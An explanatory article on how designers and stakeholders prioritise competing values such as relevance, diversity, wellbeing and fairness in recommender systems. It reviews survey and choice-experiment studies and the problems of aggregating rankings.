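# How Stakeholders Rank and Understand Competing Values in Recommender System Design

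## Recommender systems, the people they affect, and what counts as a value

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person. Such systems fill social media feeds, choose the next song or video, pick stories for news apps, and suggest products, jobs and adverts. Unlike search engines, they usually work without an explicit query, which matters for news because people cannot search for an event they have not heard of. A feed has only a few prominent places but may draw on billions of items, so the people who build the system have to decide what makes one item a better choice than another. The obvious criterion is relevance to the user's interests, but they can also consider diversity, wellbeing and fairness to the people who made the items, and these criteria often lead to different choices.

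### From predictions to an ordered list

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) give a simplified description of the usual design. They included academics and staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, and they drew on their working experience because companies publish little about how they build these systems. They revised the account for a journal in 2024, so it describes practice up to that year.

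Recommendation happens in stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a person opens the app, candidate generation quickly and roughly narrows the remaining items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit them. Ranking then scores each candidate, and those with the highest scores become the recommendations. Many systems then re-rank the list by comparing its items with one another, for instance to keep a single topic from filling it. This takes a separate stage because diversity is a property of a set of items rather than of any one item.

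Most of the personal tailoring happens in the ranking stage. For each candidate the system predicts how likely this person is to respond in various ways, such as clicking, watching to the end, commenting or sharing. It can also predict answers to a survey. Facebook, for example, has asked some users whether particular posts were worth their time, and companies commonly train models on a small number of survey answers to estimate what everyone else would have said. The score is typically a weighted sum:

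score = (weight 1 × probability of response 1) + (weight 2 × probability of response 2) + … + other signals

The other signals may include the credibility of the source, but this example leaves them out. It uses two invented videos, a clip of a quarrel and a cooking lesson. For each video, the system predicts whether the viewer will comment and whether they will say "yes" when asked if it was worth their time. The weight on "yes" stays at 1, and only the weight on comments changes.

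| Video | Chance of a comment | Chance of "worth my time" | Score if a comment weighs 10 | Score if a comment weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The quarrel ranks first with the heavier weight, and the cooking lesson ranks first with the lighter one. The order flips at a weight of 3.75. The viewer, the videos and the predictions are the same in both cases. Designers could not settle which weight to use by making the predictions more accurate, because the weight expresses how much a comment matters compared with whether the viewer thinks the time was well spent. A team that tries several weights and keeps whichever one retains the most subscribers still makes a value judgement when it chooses retention as the test.

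Engineers informally call ranking by predicted reactions "optimising for engagement". Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that occurs in ordinary use of a platform and that someone believes correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. By that definition, engagement is always a proxy for value, and some behaviours are better proxies than others.

### Who has a stake

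The two scores covered only the viewer's side, but the cook who filmed the lesson also gains or loses depending on the weight given to comments. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, sort the people a recommender affects by their relation to the flow of items. Consumers are the users who receive recommendations. Item providers create the items or are responsible for them. The system stakeholder is the organisation that owns and runs the recommender. Upstream stakeholders are affected through the providers but don't supply items themselves, and downstream stakeholders are affected through what consumers choose. Third parties never deal with the system directly but have an interest in how it operates or bear some of its consequences.

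Burke and colleagues illustrate most of these positions with a hypothetical music streaming service:

| Position | In the music service | What they want from it | How one might measure that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Artist or songwriter | Money, reputation and recognition | Royalties, exposure, places on playlists |
| Provider | Music label | Money, a growing market, help in planning releases | Revenue, exposure, listening trends |
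| System | Streaming service | Money, customer loyalty | Revenue, customer retention |
| Consumer | Listener | Enjoyment, wellbeing, personal development | Ratings, reviews, musical knowledge, sharing |
| Downstream | Concert venue | Money, a growing market, help in planning its schedule | Ticket and merchandise sales |

Their example of a third party comes from job recommendation, where a government agency that guards against hiring discrimination can impose legally binding requirements on the platform. A consumer-protection authority could play the same role for the music service.

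The boundaries between these roles depend on the arrangement. If a label is the provider, the performing artist is upstream, like the songwriter, but a singer who releases her own recordings would be a provider herself. Parties that all want to make money can still have conflicting interests. An operator that earns more from popular songs has a reason to favour them, and doing so makes artists who are still trying to find an audience less visible. Platforms seldom discuss such trade-offs in public. Burke and colleagues note a rare exception at the bottom of Spotify's page on recommendations, where the company acknowledges that the cost of content, or whether it can make money from it, may influence what it recommends.

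### What a value is, and what it is not

Design research uses the word "value" to mean more than the price something would fetch. Stray and colleagues take their definition from the computer scientists Alan Borning and Michael Muller, who in 2012 described values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, had already used this wording, with examples ranging from friendship and education to morning tea and clean air. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) adds a focus on ethics and morality. The earlier, broader definition suits recommenders better, because people can care a lot about being entertained without seeing it as a moral matter.

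Four related ideas are easy to confuse with values. One is a preference, a leaning towards one option over another on a particular occasion. A listener may prefer a familiar song tonight and still think it important to discover new music. Burke and colleagues describe values as standards people use to select and evaluate actions. The listener can therefore judge her choices that evening by her values and be dissatisfied with them, but the log of what she played records only the choices.

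A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow. "Do not discriminate in hiring" is a norm, and fairness is a value people appeal to when they defend it. Two people can care equally about fairness and still disagree about the rule.

Metrics are numbers that stand in for a value once somebody has operationalised it, or made it measurable. They rarely capture the whole value. Stray and colleagues give the example of time spent on a page as a sign of satisfaction. If older users read more slowly, the metric will overstate their satisfaction. Stray and colleagues add that a metric tends to lose its meaning once people know that important decisions depend on it, as test scores do when teachers start teaching to the test.

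Business goals, such as revenue or subscriber retention, are outcomes an organisation pursues for its own benefit, but usage varies. Burke and colleagues list economic and business-related *values*, such as profit, market growth and brand strength, alongside human and societal ones. They distinguish values, which are general, from goals, which translate values into objectives for a particular setting, and from measures and metrics, which track progress towards those goals. In those terms, retention is a measure of customer loyalty, and pursuing loyalty does not show that a service's listeners are better off.

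Friedman and colleagues point out that facts do not by themselves entail values. A researcher can establish from a survey that most listeners put discovery above familiarity, but concluding that the service ought to do the same takes another argument, particularly if the artists or the label disagree.

### Three ways of investigating values

Most of this vocabulary comes from value-sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s for considering human values throughout the making of a technology. Designers move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store in a person's browser, shows how this works.

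In the conceptual part, researchers work out whom a technology affects, which values are at issue and what those values mean. In the research on cookies, the value was informed consent. The researchers drew on the ethics of experiments with human subjects and broke consent down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement.

A technical investigation focuses on the technology itself and what its properties make easy or hard. The team evaluated successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, from 1995 to 1999, against the five criteria. Browsers disclosed more about cookies over that time, but in 1999 they still accepted all cookies by default, as they had in 1995. The team then redesigned the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar displayed each cookie as a site set it.

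Empirical investigations study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or records of behaviour. Evaluations during the redesign showed that people who face too many requests for consent may end up accepting or declining by rote. This finding led the team to add minimal distraction, a criterion it had not thought of at the start, to its account of the value.

In recommender design, working out what "diversity" should mean is conceptual work, and tracing how a given weight changes the feed is technical work. Asking editors or listeners which values should take priority is empirical work, and studies in which stakeholders rank values belong mainly in this category. Friedman and colleagues list two questions for empirical work: how stakeholders prioritise competing values, and whether what people say matches what they do. Researchers can use a ranking exercise to answer only the first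 question.

Proponents of the method also distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. The listener is a direct stakeholder, and the concert venue may well be an indirect one. *About VSD*, an introduction on the method's website, separates the designers' own values from those the technology explicitly supports and from those of the stakeholders. This separation matters when a researcher interviews practitioners, the engineers, product managers and editors who build or manage recommenders. Asked which value matters most, an engineer at the music service could name a personal concern for unknown artists or the system's stated purpose, customer loyalty.

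Values can also conflict. Friedman, Hendry and Borning call these conflicts value tensions and say they occur within a single person as well as between individuals, groups and institutions. Stray and colleagues give the example of privacy and usefulness. A platform that infers from someone's behaviour that they may have a disease could direct them to early help, but many people would not want a platform to make that inference.

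### A list of values without an order

Researchers who ask people to rank values must first choose which values to include. Stray and colleagues drew up a list for recommenders from four earlier compilations: a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, a large user research project at the BBC, and two documents from the engineering body IEEE, one on measures of wellbeing and one on ethical system design. To these they added virtues from the philosophy of technology, the feminist ethic of care and African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people. They refined the list with the help of a survey and a workshop at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups.

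They aimed at a middle level of abstraction. "Do good" would be too general to guide anyone, and a particular metric would be too specific to carry over from news to music. The journal version has 32 values under six themes: usefulness, wellbeing, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values. An appendix covers all of them except entertainment, and gives each an interpretation, possible indicators and examples of a design that might promote it. Seven of the entries, in shortened form:

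| Value | What it asks of a recommender | Example indicator | Example design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Provide a useful service | Long-term retention, satisfaction surveys | Show more of what people rate highly |
| Control | Let users shape what they see and how their own content spreads | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed" | Settings for the recommender |
| Wellbeing | Show content that brings contentment and joy, at once and over time | Satisfaction with Life Scale | Screen-time limits |
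| Recognition | Give others ways to acknowledge a user's worth | Social Inclusion Scale | LinkedIn's "celebrate" button |
| Fairness | Distribute benefits, harms and risks in a morally justifiable way | Fairness metrics | Fairness measures in the system's objective |
| Diversity | Help citizens form views from varied sources; let cultures find expression | Diversity metrics for a feed, diversity as users perceive it | Wider range of topics and sources |
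| Tradition and history | Keep shared heritage alive | Share of locally produced content | Promotion of cultural events |

Some entries are closer to practice than others. The suggested indicator for progress is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which changes to a feed are unlikely to affect, and the authors know of no design that would serve progress. The indicator for usefulness is retention, which the streaming service would track anyway for commercial reasons, so a rise in retention is not enough to tell whether the system is serving usefulness or the service's commercial aims.

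Stray and colleagues also observe that many of the values work more like means than ends. Ethicists in medicine often treat respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good) and justice as primary, needing no further value to justify them. Privacy, agency, control, transparency, accessibility and accountability seem to get much of their importance from contributing to those principles. This complicates any ranking, because someone who places transparency low may care little about it, or may care a great deal about autonomy but doubt that explaining an algorithm does much to support it. The list also combines "Agency, Autonomy, Efficacy" in a single entry, so anyone rating it rates a means and an end together.

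The paper expressly declines to prioritise or rank the values. Its description of how a company might build a value into a product assumes that somebody has already chosen that value. It names the lack of an agreed process for making that choice with all the stakeholders as a major open problem.

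## How values are ranked, and how the order changes with the group and the kind of recommender

One way to choose which values to build into a recommender is to ask the people it affects what matters most to them. Their answers depend partly on how the researcher asks. A music listener might rate both relevance and wellbeing five out of five, but pick one straight away if she could only have one.

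### Ways of asking

Researchers have several methods to choose from, and each leaves something out:

| Method | What a listener might answer | What the researcher still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Relevance 5, wellbeing 5, diversity 4 | What she would give up to get more of something else |
| Forced ranking | Relevance, then wellbeing, then diversity | Whether the distances between the places are large or small |
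| Pairwise comparison | Relevance over wellbeing, wellbeing over diversity, relevance over diversity | How strongly she holds each preference |
| Budget | Six coins to relevance, three to wellbeing, one to diversity | Whether she would refuse a service that had no diversity at all |
| Trade-off question | Takes the service with slightly worse song choices and fewer late nights | Where her limits lie, if she has any |
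| Minimum threshold | Won't use a service that keeps her up more than five nights a month, however good the music | How she would choose among services that pass |

People can rate a long list of values quickly. But they can give as many high scores as they like, so most values can end up near the top of the scale. A forced ranking prevents this, but it also makes people separate values they regard as equal. In a ranking of the 32 values that Stray and colleagues compiled, the middle places would probably be close to arbitrary.

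Comparing two values at a time is easier, but a list of *n* values contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 66 pairs for twelve values and 496 for 32. Researchers usually ask about only some of the pairs. They can also have people compare concrete cases instead of abstract values, as in WeBuildAI, a project on distributing donated food.

People can show how strongly they prefer something when they divide a fixed budget, because giving more to one option leaves less for the others. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults ten coins to divide among eight social media posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample, who took part in October or December 2024, gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to posts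 from low-quality ones.

The researcher still has to interpret how people divide their coins. Kim and colleagues treated one coin or none for low-quality news as a sign that the person wanted to avoid it. But someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would have given two posts two coins each and the other six one each. Any low-quality news among those six would have counted as something the person wanted to avoid.

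Market researchers often have people choose between whole products instead. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes this method, called conjoint analysis. Each product is a bundle of attributes, such as price or privacy protection, and each attribute has several levels. In early versions, people rated the bundles. In the discrete choice experiment, which is now standard, they repeatedly pick one bundle from a small set, which is closer to how people buy things or make decisions. A statistical model then estimates how much each attribute contributed to their choices.

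Direct questions remain useful alongside such choices. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examined whether users would share data to help monitor systems for unfairness, using both a direct ranking of attributes and a conjoint task. The rationale was that ranking lets people express simply what they think matters, while the conjoint task makes them face realistic trade-offs.

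A platform could also let each user set the weights, as in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), where users weighted 19 values for their own social media feeds. This removes the need to combine different people's answers, but only for those who use the controls, and somebody still has to choose the default for everyone else. In *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's summary of a September 2020 workshop, participants who ran recommenders said that only one or two per cent of their users adjusted a control.

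### Combining the answers

Suppose that five listeners rate relevance 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and that all five rate wellbeing 4. Which value comes first depends on how one summarises the ratings:

| Summary | Relevance | Wellbeing | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners who rate it above the other value | 3 | 2 | Relevance |
| Median | 5 | 4 | Relevance |
| Mean | 3.4 | 4.0 | Wellbeing |
| Listeners who rate it 4 or 5 | 3 | 5 | Wellbeing |

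Three of the five listeners rate relevance one point above wellbeing, but the other two rate wellbeing three points above relevance, so wellbeing has the higher mean. Comparing means makes sense only if a point means the same thing for every listener and everywhere on the scale, so that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Counting how many listeners prefer each value doesn't require this assumption, but it ignores how strongly the two listeners in the minority feel.

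Which values are on the list can also affect the result. Suppose all five listeners rate diversity 2. Three of them now rank the values relevance, wellbeing, diversity, and two rank them wellbeing, diversity, relevance. A common way to combine rankings is to give two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Wellbeing then gets 7 points, relevance 6 and diversity 2. If diversity were not on the list, relevance would win by three votes to two. Including diversity changes the winner even though nobody puts it first and nobody has changed their mind about relevance or wellbeing.

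Majority voting has a different problem. Take three groups of equal size:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Relevance | Diversity | Wellbeing |
| B | Wellbeing | Relevance | Diversity |
| C | Diversity | Wellbeing | Relevance |

If A, B and C vote on one pair at a time, relevance beats diversity (A and B prefer it), diversity beats wellbeing (A and C), and wellbeing beats relevance (B and C). The majority preferences form a cycle, a paradox that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. The points method doesn't resolve it, because each value gets the same number of points.

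If the groups vote between two values at a time, with the winner advancing to the next round, whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the outcome. If they vote between relevance and diversity first, relevance wins that round and then loses to wellbeing. If they start with diversity and wellbeing, relevance wins overall, and if they start with wellbeing and relevance, diversity does.

A better voting rule would not entirely remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four modest-looking conditions at once. The rule must produce an order whatever rankings people submit, respect any preference that everybody shares, prevent any one person from dictating the result, and order any two options based only on how people order those two. Majority voting fails the first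 condition because it can produce a cycle instead of an order. The points method fails the last because where people rank diversity can affect whether relevance or wellbeing ranks higher.

The example also gives each group the same weight. If the researchers weighted each person equally instead, a group with more than half the people would always determine the overall order. Listeners to a music service vastly outnumber its artists and labels, so the choice of weighting could determine the result before the researchers collect any answers.

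### How much of a gain, for how much of a loss

Asking which value is more important has a further problem, because the answer can depend on amounts that the question doesn't mention. Suppose a listener says that relevance matters more to her than wellbeing. If the service could either raise the share of songs she likes from 80 in 100 to 81 or cut the number of nights a month when the app keeps her up too late from ten to two, she would reasonably choose fewer late nights. But if avoiding just one late night meant that the share of songs she likes fell from 80 in 100 to 40, she would choose relevance.

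Her values are the same in both cases. If she considers one late night as bad as losing two liked songs in every 100, the first choice is between a gain of 1 and a gain of 16, and in the second she would lose 40 to gain 2. Saying that relevance matters more to her is not exactly false, but nobody could work out either decision from it.

Decision analysts deal with this by stating the range. In swing weighting, they ask people to imagine a product at the worst plausible level on every attribute and say which attribute they would raise to its best level first. They then weight the other attributes relative to that one. The weights apply only to the ranges in the question, so a team that later considers much larger changes has to ask again.

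Ratings that don't specify how much of each value is at stake may also reflect the recommendations users currently get. A user who finds her recommendations relevant but boringly similar may rate diversity higher simply because she has too little of it. If the service made them more varied, her rating could fall without any change in what she considers important in life.

Some people also have limits that they won't trade against anything. Take three designs for a feed, with invented scores out of ten:

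| Design | Relevance | Wellbeing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 10 |

A user who weights relevance and wellbeing equally prefers feed A. If she also refuses any feed that scores below 5 on wellbeing, B becomes the best choice, however relevant A is. Moderation already sets limits of this kind.

A ranking of the two values would not reveal this user's limit. Researchers have to ask about limits directly, or at least let people refuse. In the study of fairness monitoring, each choice offered two designs and a "none of these" option. The researchers added that option to reduce bias from forced choices, but a person with a firm limit could also use it to reject both designs.

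### The Partnership on AI survey

According to the 2022 version of Stray and colleagues' paper, the Partnership on AI surveyed its members who had an interest in recommender systems, about 40 people. Each chose a kind of recommender, such as social media or a news aggregator, and then rated how important each value on the draft list was for that kind. At a later workshop, the 40 participants discussed in small groups how the values apply to recommenders.

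The journal version leaves out the rating task but describes the participants in more detail. Stray and colleagues report that about 40 people responded to a broad invitation to the Partnership's member organisations. Of the 29 who identified themselves in a survey before the workshop, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from academic institutions. Almost all the participants were based in the United States. The researchers combined the earlier compilations with values from the workshop transcripts, literature that participants recommended and a brief survey after the workshop. They then merged and edited the entries over several rounds.

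Neither version includes any scores, so the paper doesn't show whether these experts thought, for example, that diversity matters more for news than for music. They were helping Stray and colleagues improve a list, which didn't require ranking its items.

Scores from this design would in any case be a weak basis for comparing kinds of recommender. The members chose which kind to rate, so those who chose social media may have differed in their work or outlook from those who chose news, and a gap between their ratings could reflect that difference as much as the systems. The groups would also have been small, with ten people each if the 40 members had divided evenly among four kinds. Assigning the kinds at random, or having every member rate several, would have made the comparison fairer.

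This may have been the workshop of September 2020, but the available accounts don't establish that the September participants rated any values. The Partnership on AI account of that event also reports 40 participants and says that they contributed research articles to a reading list. The workshop covered how recommenders choose content, what their goal should be if not engagement, and which technical methods could support such goals. The account mentions neither a draft list of values nor a rating task. Stray and colleagues give no date for their workshop and cite a November 2021 post for it, *If We Want Platforms to Think Beyond Engagement* (Leibowicz, Sehat and colleagues, 2021).

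### Practitioners, crowdworkers and the public

A larger survey does come with numbers, although it concerns AI systems in general. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared three groups in the United States:

- 743 members of the public, whom the survey company Qualtrics recruited to match the census on gender, age, race, region and household income
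- 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and had probably helped to train AI models by labelling data
- 175 AI practitioners, of whom 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came through mailing lists at a large technology company

The researchers excluded everyone who failed more than one attention check, which left 516 people in the public sample and 607 and 140 in the other two. The public sample lost 31% of its members and the others about 20% each, so the remaining 516 may match the census less closely than the original 743 did.

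Jakesch and colleagues took most of their 12 values from published guidelines on AI ethics. The values were transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, social good, inclusiveness, dignity, solidarity and sustainability. People in pilot surveys had trouble with "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", two standard terms in ethics, so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". They gave each value a short explanation in plain language.

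Participants first picked the five values they thought most important for AI systems in general. If everyone had picked at random, each value would have appeared in about 42% of the selections. In the public sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers gave broadly similar answers, except that fewer picked accountability. Practitioners spread their picks more evenly, choosing fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

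Next, participants rated seven of the values on a five-point scale for particular uses of AI. They generally rated the values as very or extremely important, as one would expect when people rate each value separately. Practitioners gave lower ratings on average than the other groups. After Jakesch and colleagues adjusted for background and scenario, practitioners still rated fairness slightly but significantly lower than the public did.

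Practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness among their top five values, but they also rated it as less important. These results are compatible because picking a value depends on how it compares with the other eleven, while a low rating can come from someone who rates nearly everything low. Reporting only one of the tasks could make practitioners seem either more or less concerned about fairness than the public.

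In a third task, participants said what developers should put first when two values conflict. The task covered five of the 66 possible pairs, and earlier literature had discussed all five. All three groups favoured safety over autonomy and over transparency, and majorities favoured privacy over performance and over fairness. They disagreed most about fairness versus performance. The public was almost evenly split, and practitioners leaned more towards fairness, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for background. The paper is inconsistent about crowdworkers. Its text describes them as less likely than the public to put performance first, but its regression suggests they were more likely to.

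The questions in this task didn't include any amounts. For privacy and performance, participants read that collecting less sensitive data "may make the system's predictions less accurate", and were asked which should come first. Someone who imagined a barely noticeable loss of accuracy was in effect answering a different question from someone who imagined a useless system. A product team therefore can't use agreement that privacy comes first to work out how much accuracy people would give up for it.

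Part of the gap between practitioners and the public comes from differences in the makeup of the two samples. Women and Black respondents tended to rate the values as more important, and the practitioner sample was 40% women and 2.2% Black, compared with 52% and 15% in the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Political leaning accounts for a larger share, about 27%, of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness, as 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, twice the proportion in the public sample. People who reported experiences of discrimination were more likely to put fairness before privacy, but no more likely than others to put it before performance.

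All these differences are between group averages, and people within each group varied a great deal. Group, background and scenario together explained 7% to 15% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the value, and only 3% to 8% of the variation in the answers about conflicts. It is therefore hard to predict what someone will put first just from knowing that they are a practitioner.

### Films and adverts come out differently

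Jakesch and colleagues described four uses of AI: diagnosing disease, deciding on bank loans, matching adverts to web users and suggesting films on a streaming service. The last two are recommender systems, which the researchers included as the low-stakes cases.

The study's regression estimates how much each value's rating changes when the scenario is one of the recommenders instead of a bank loan. The baseline rating for the loan was around 0.8 for every value except autonomy, which was 0.62.

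| Value | Change for adverts | Change for films |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Safety | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.09 |
| Performance | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Accountability | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Transparency | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Autonomy | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |

Participants thought that almost every value mattered less when a system recommended films. The drop was about twice as large for accountability, fairness and transparency as for privacy and safety, so the values' relative priority changed too. Accountability dropped much less for adverts than for films.

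When performance conflicted with fairness, participants also ranked the two differently by recommender, putting performance first for films and fairness first for adverts. Perhaps a poor film suggestion seems like a wasted evening, while people have heard of job or housing adverts that exclude some groups, but the survey didn't test that explanation. The percentages by scenario pool all three samples, and crowdworkers made up 48% of the people in the analysis and practitioners 11%.

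Each participant rated three values in one scenario, three in another and one in a third. This kept the survey short, and the researchers randomised the arrangement, so comparisons between scenarios are fair on average. But no participant rated the complete set of values for films, so the survey did not produce individual rankings for a film service.

Some of the survey's definitions fit recommenders better than others. It defined performance as results that are "useful, accurate and produced with minimal delay", which is close to relevance. It defined fairness as a system working equally well for people of every race, gender, sexual orientation and ability. This covers the viewers of a streaming service but largely leaves out the film-makers who want the service to show their work. The survey's list of values did not include diversity among the recommended items. The closest value to wellbeing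 was social good, which participants could pick in the general task but didn't rate for films or adverts.

The survey therefore can't show how people would rank relevance, diversity and wellbeing, and none of its scenarios was a news app or a social media feed. The practitioners worked in AI and machine learning generally and did not necessarily build recommenders. The finding that priorities depend on the application still applies to recommenders. Participants' answers differed between loans and films, and even between films and adverts, so a company that took its priority order from a survey about "AI" would miss these differences.

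Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how each group understood the values. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of how people who build AI agents reason about ethics, similarly criticizes the survey for recording which value people chose but not the stakeholders or ethical frameworks they had in mind. For example, two people who both choose fairness over performance may be worried about harm to different people.

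### A choice experiment in four countries

Jakesch and colleagues expected to find even sharper disagreement outside the Western world. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, using a discrete choice experiment with 829 people (246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to imagine medical treatment, a loan application or a course taught by AI. Each participant chose 11 times between two AI systems, each with four ethical principles from a list of 11.

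The researchers estimated a weight for each principle. The appeal of a system, *V*, is the sum of the weights of its principles, and the chance that a person chooses system A over system B is:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Privacy had the largest weight overall, at 0.23, followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Solidarity was the baseline, set at zero, and sustainability was not significantly above it. These differences are modest, and much smaller than a ranked list would suggest. If two systems differ only in that one offers privacy and the other offers solidarity, the model predicts that 56% of people will choose the one with privacy.

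The order of values changed with the kind of recommender and the participants' country. Participants gave avoiding harm more weight in the medical case and less for loans, where justice and fairness came first. In education, they gave less weight than average to fairness, avoiding harm and transparency. Participants in China gave privacy about a third of the weight it received overall and ranked it below fairness and transparency, while Australians gave both privacy and avoiding harm considerably more weight than average.

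Carroll and colleagues then sorted participants by the pattern of their choices and found four types. The chances in this table follow from the weights and the formula:

| Type | Share of participants | Weight of privacy | Chance of choosing privacy over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 1.57 | 83% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.24 | 56% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.01 | 50% |
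| Safety-conscious | 8% | 0.67 | 66% |

The overall figure of 56% describes the moderates well but hardly anyone else. For the largest type, only responsibility had a weight significantly different from zero, and that weight was small. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people trust institutions to handle ethics and see no need to engage with the details. But weights near zero could also come from people who clicked nearly at random, or who saw little difference between the short descriptions. The attention check came at the start of the survey, so it would not have caught people who lost interest during the 11 choices.

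Like the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the experiment didn't measure how much of a value people wanted. A system was either designed with privacy in mind or it wasn't, so participants couldn't say how much privacy they wanted. They also had to choose one of the two systems, so the results don't show the least privacy anyone would accept. The systems dealt with diagnoses, loans and courses, so the results may not apply to feeds of songs or news.

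For its *Digital News Report 2025*, the Reuters Institute, a centre for research on journalism in Oxford, asked people in 27 markets how comfortable they were with websites and apps that automatically select different kinds of content for them. This comparison measured comfort rather than values. Comfort was highest for weather, at 63%, according to an episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast*. Majorities were also comfortable with automatic selection of music and online television, compared with close to half for news.

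Someone who is uneasy about automated news selection may fear missing an important story or seeing only one side of an argument. An editor would address the first fear by promoting major stories to everyone and the second by widening the range of viewpoints, so the editor cannot decide which value to put first from readers' level of comfort alone.

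## Relevance and quality as practitioners measure them and as users judge them

People who ask for "good recommendations" may have relevance, accuracy, usefulness or satisfaction in mind, and a recommendation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Even so, relevance seems easier to agree on than diversity or wellbeing, because hardly anyone wants recommendations that don't suit them.

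A woman opens an app to order lunch. The app lists the noodle shop where she eats every Tuesday first, and she orders from it again. The shop is relevant because it fits her tastes. The recommendation is also accurate in the sense engineers usually intend, because the system predicted an order and she placed one. It isn't very useful, since she would have gone to the same shop anyway. Her satisfaction depends partly on whether the noodles arrive hot.

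A dumpling restaurant she has never heard of appears further down the list. She doesn't tap on it, so the recommendation counts as a miss. A week later she remembers the name, orders from it and is delighted. The dumpling restaurant was the more useful recommendation, even though the noodle shop scored higher on accuracy.

Researchers often have only logs of what users did, so they use behaviour as a proxy for relevance. *FlexRec* (2026), a method for adapting recommenders to different needs, uses the share of a short video that someone watches as its relevance score. By that measure, a ten-second clip that a viewer watches to the end is more relevant to her than a repair video she leaves halfway through because she has found the step she needed.

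Measures of user behaviour can also conflict. *CLEAR* (2026) compared two sets of Instagram Reels recommendations shown to the same group of viewers, videos the system had linked to interests the viewers had declared and other videos. Viewers liked 11.55% of the linked videos and 9.90% of the others, but they also skipped the linked videos within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and spent 10% less time on each one. The comparison was not an experiment, so the videos may have differed in other ways, such as length.

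Users' direct judgments also depend on the question asked. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. After a video, some users rated how well it matched their interests, others whether it was worth their time, and others how likely they were to return for more like it. Intention to return had a correlation of 0.58 with interest match and 0.63 with time well spent (1 would be a perfect correlation). It was closer to interest match for videos about celebrities, technology or fashion, and closer to time well spent for videos about learning or do-it-yourself. A platform that asked only about interests would therefore miss part of why users intend to return for more instructional videos.

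### Thirty interviews about one platform

In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners and users about the same kind of recommender. They studied a large Chinese local-services platform, where people scroll through recommended shops to order meals or find entertainment.

The researchers first drew a list of values from earlier literature and took it to two focus groups of six or seven people. Each group included at least two practitioners, two human-computer interaction researchers and two frequent users who considered themselves sensitive to values. The researchers kept every value that at least one group retained. In April and May 2021, they interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners (six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects). They asked interviewees what they cared about, how they understood each value and how well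 the platform served it.

The team settled on five values: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. Recommendation quality covered accuracy, diversity and novelty. Chen and colleagues defined accuracy as alignment with users' interests, which is what relevance means here. The practitioners, however, measured accuracy by what users did.

### How the engineers scored a list

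The engineers tested a new model on past records before trying it on real users. Their main measure was AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen item the user responded to above a randomly chosen item they didn't.

Suppose the records show that our lunch customer ordered from two of four restaurants:

| Restaurant | Model's score | Did she order? |
|---|---|---|
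| Noodles | 0.9 | Yes |
| Burgers | 0.7 | No |
| Dumplings | 0.6 | Yes |
| Salads | 0.2 | No |

There are four ways to pair a restaurant she ordered from with one she didn't. The model correctly ranks noodles above burgers, noodles above salads and dumplings above salads, but it wrongly ranks burgers above dumplings. Three of the four pairs are correct, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random rankings would average 0.5.

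The engineers also used a grouped version of AUC, which is calculated separately for each user and then averaged. This avoids comparing noodles suggested to one person with burgers suggested to another, since the two are never ranked in the same list.

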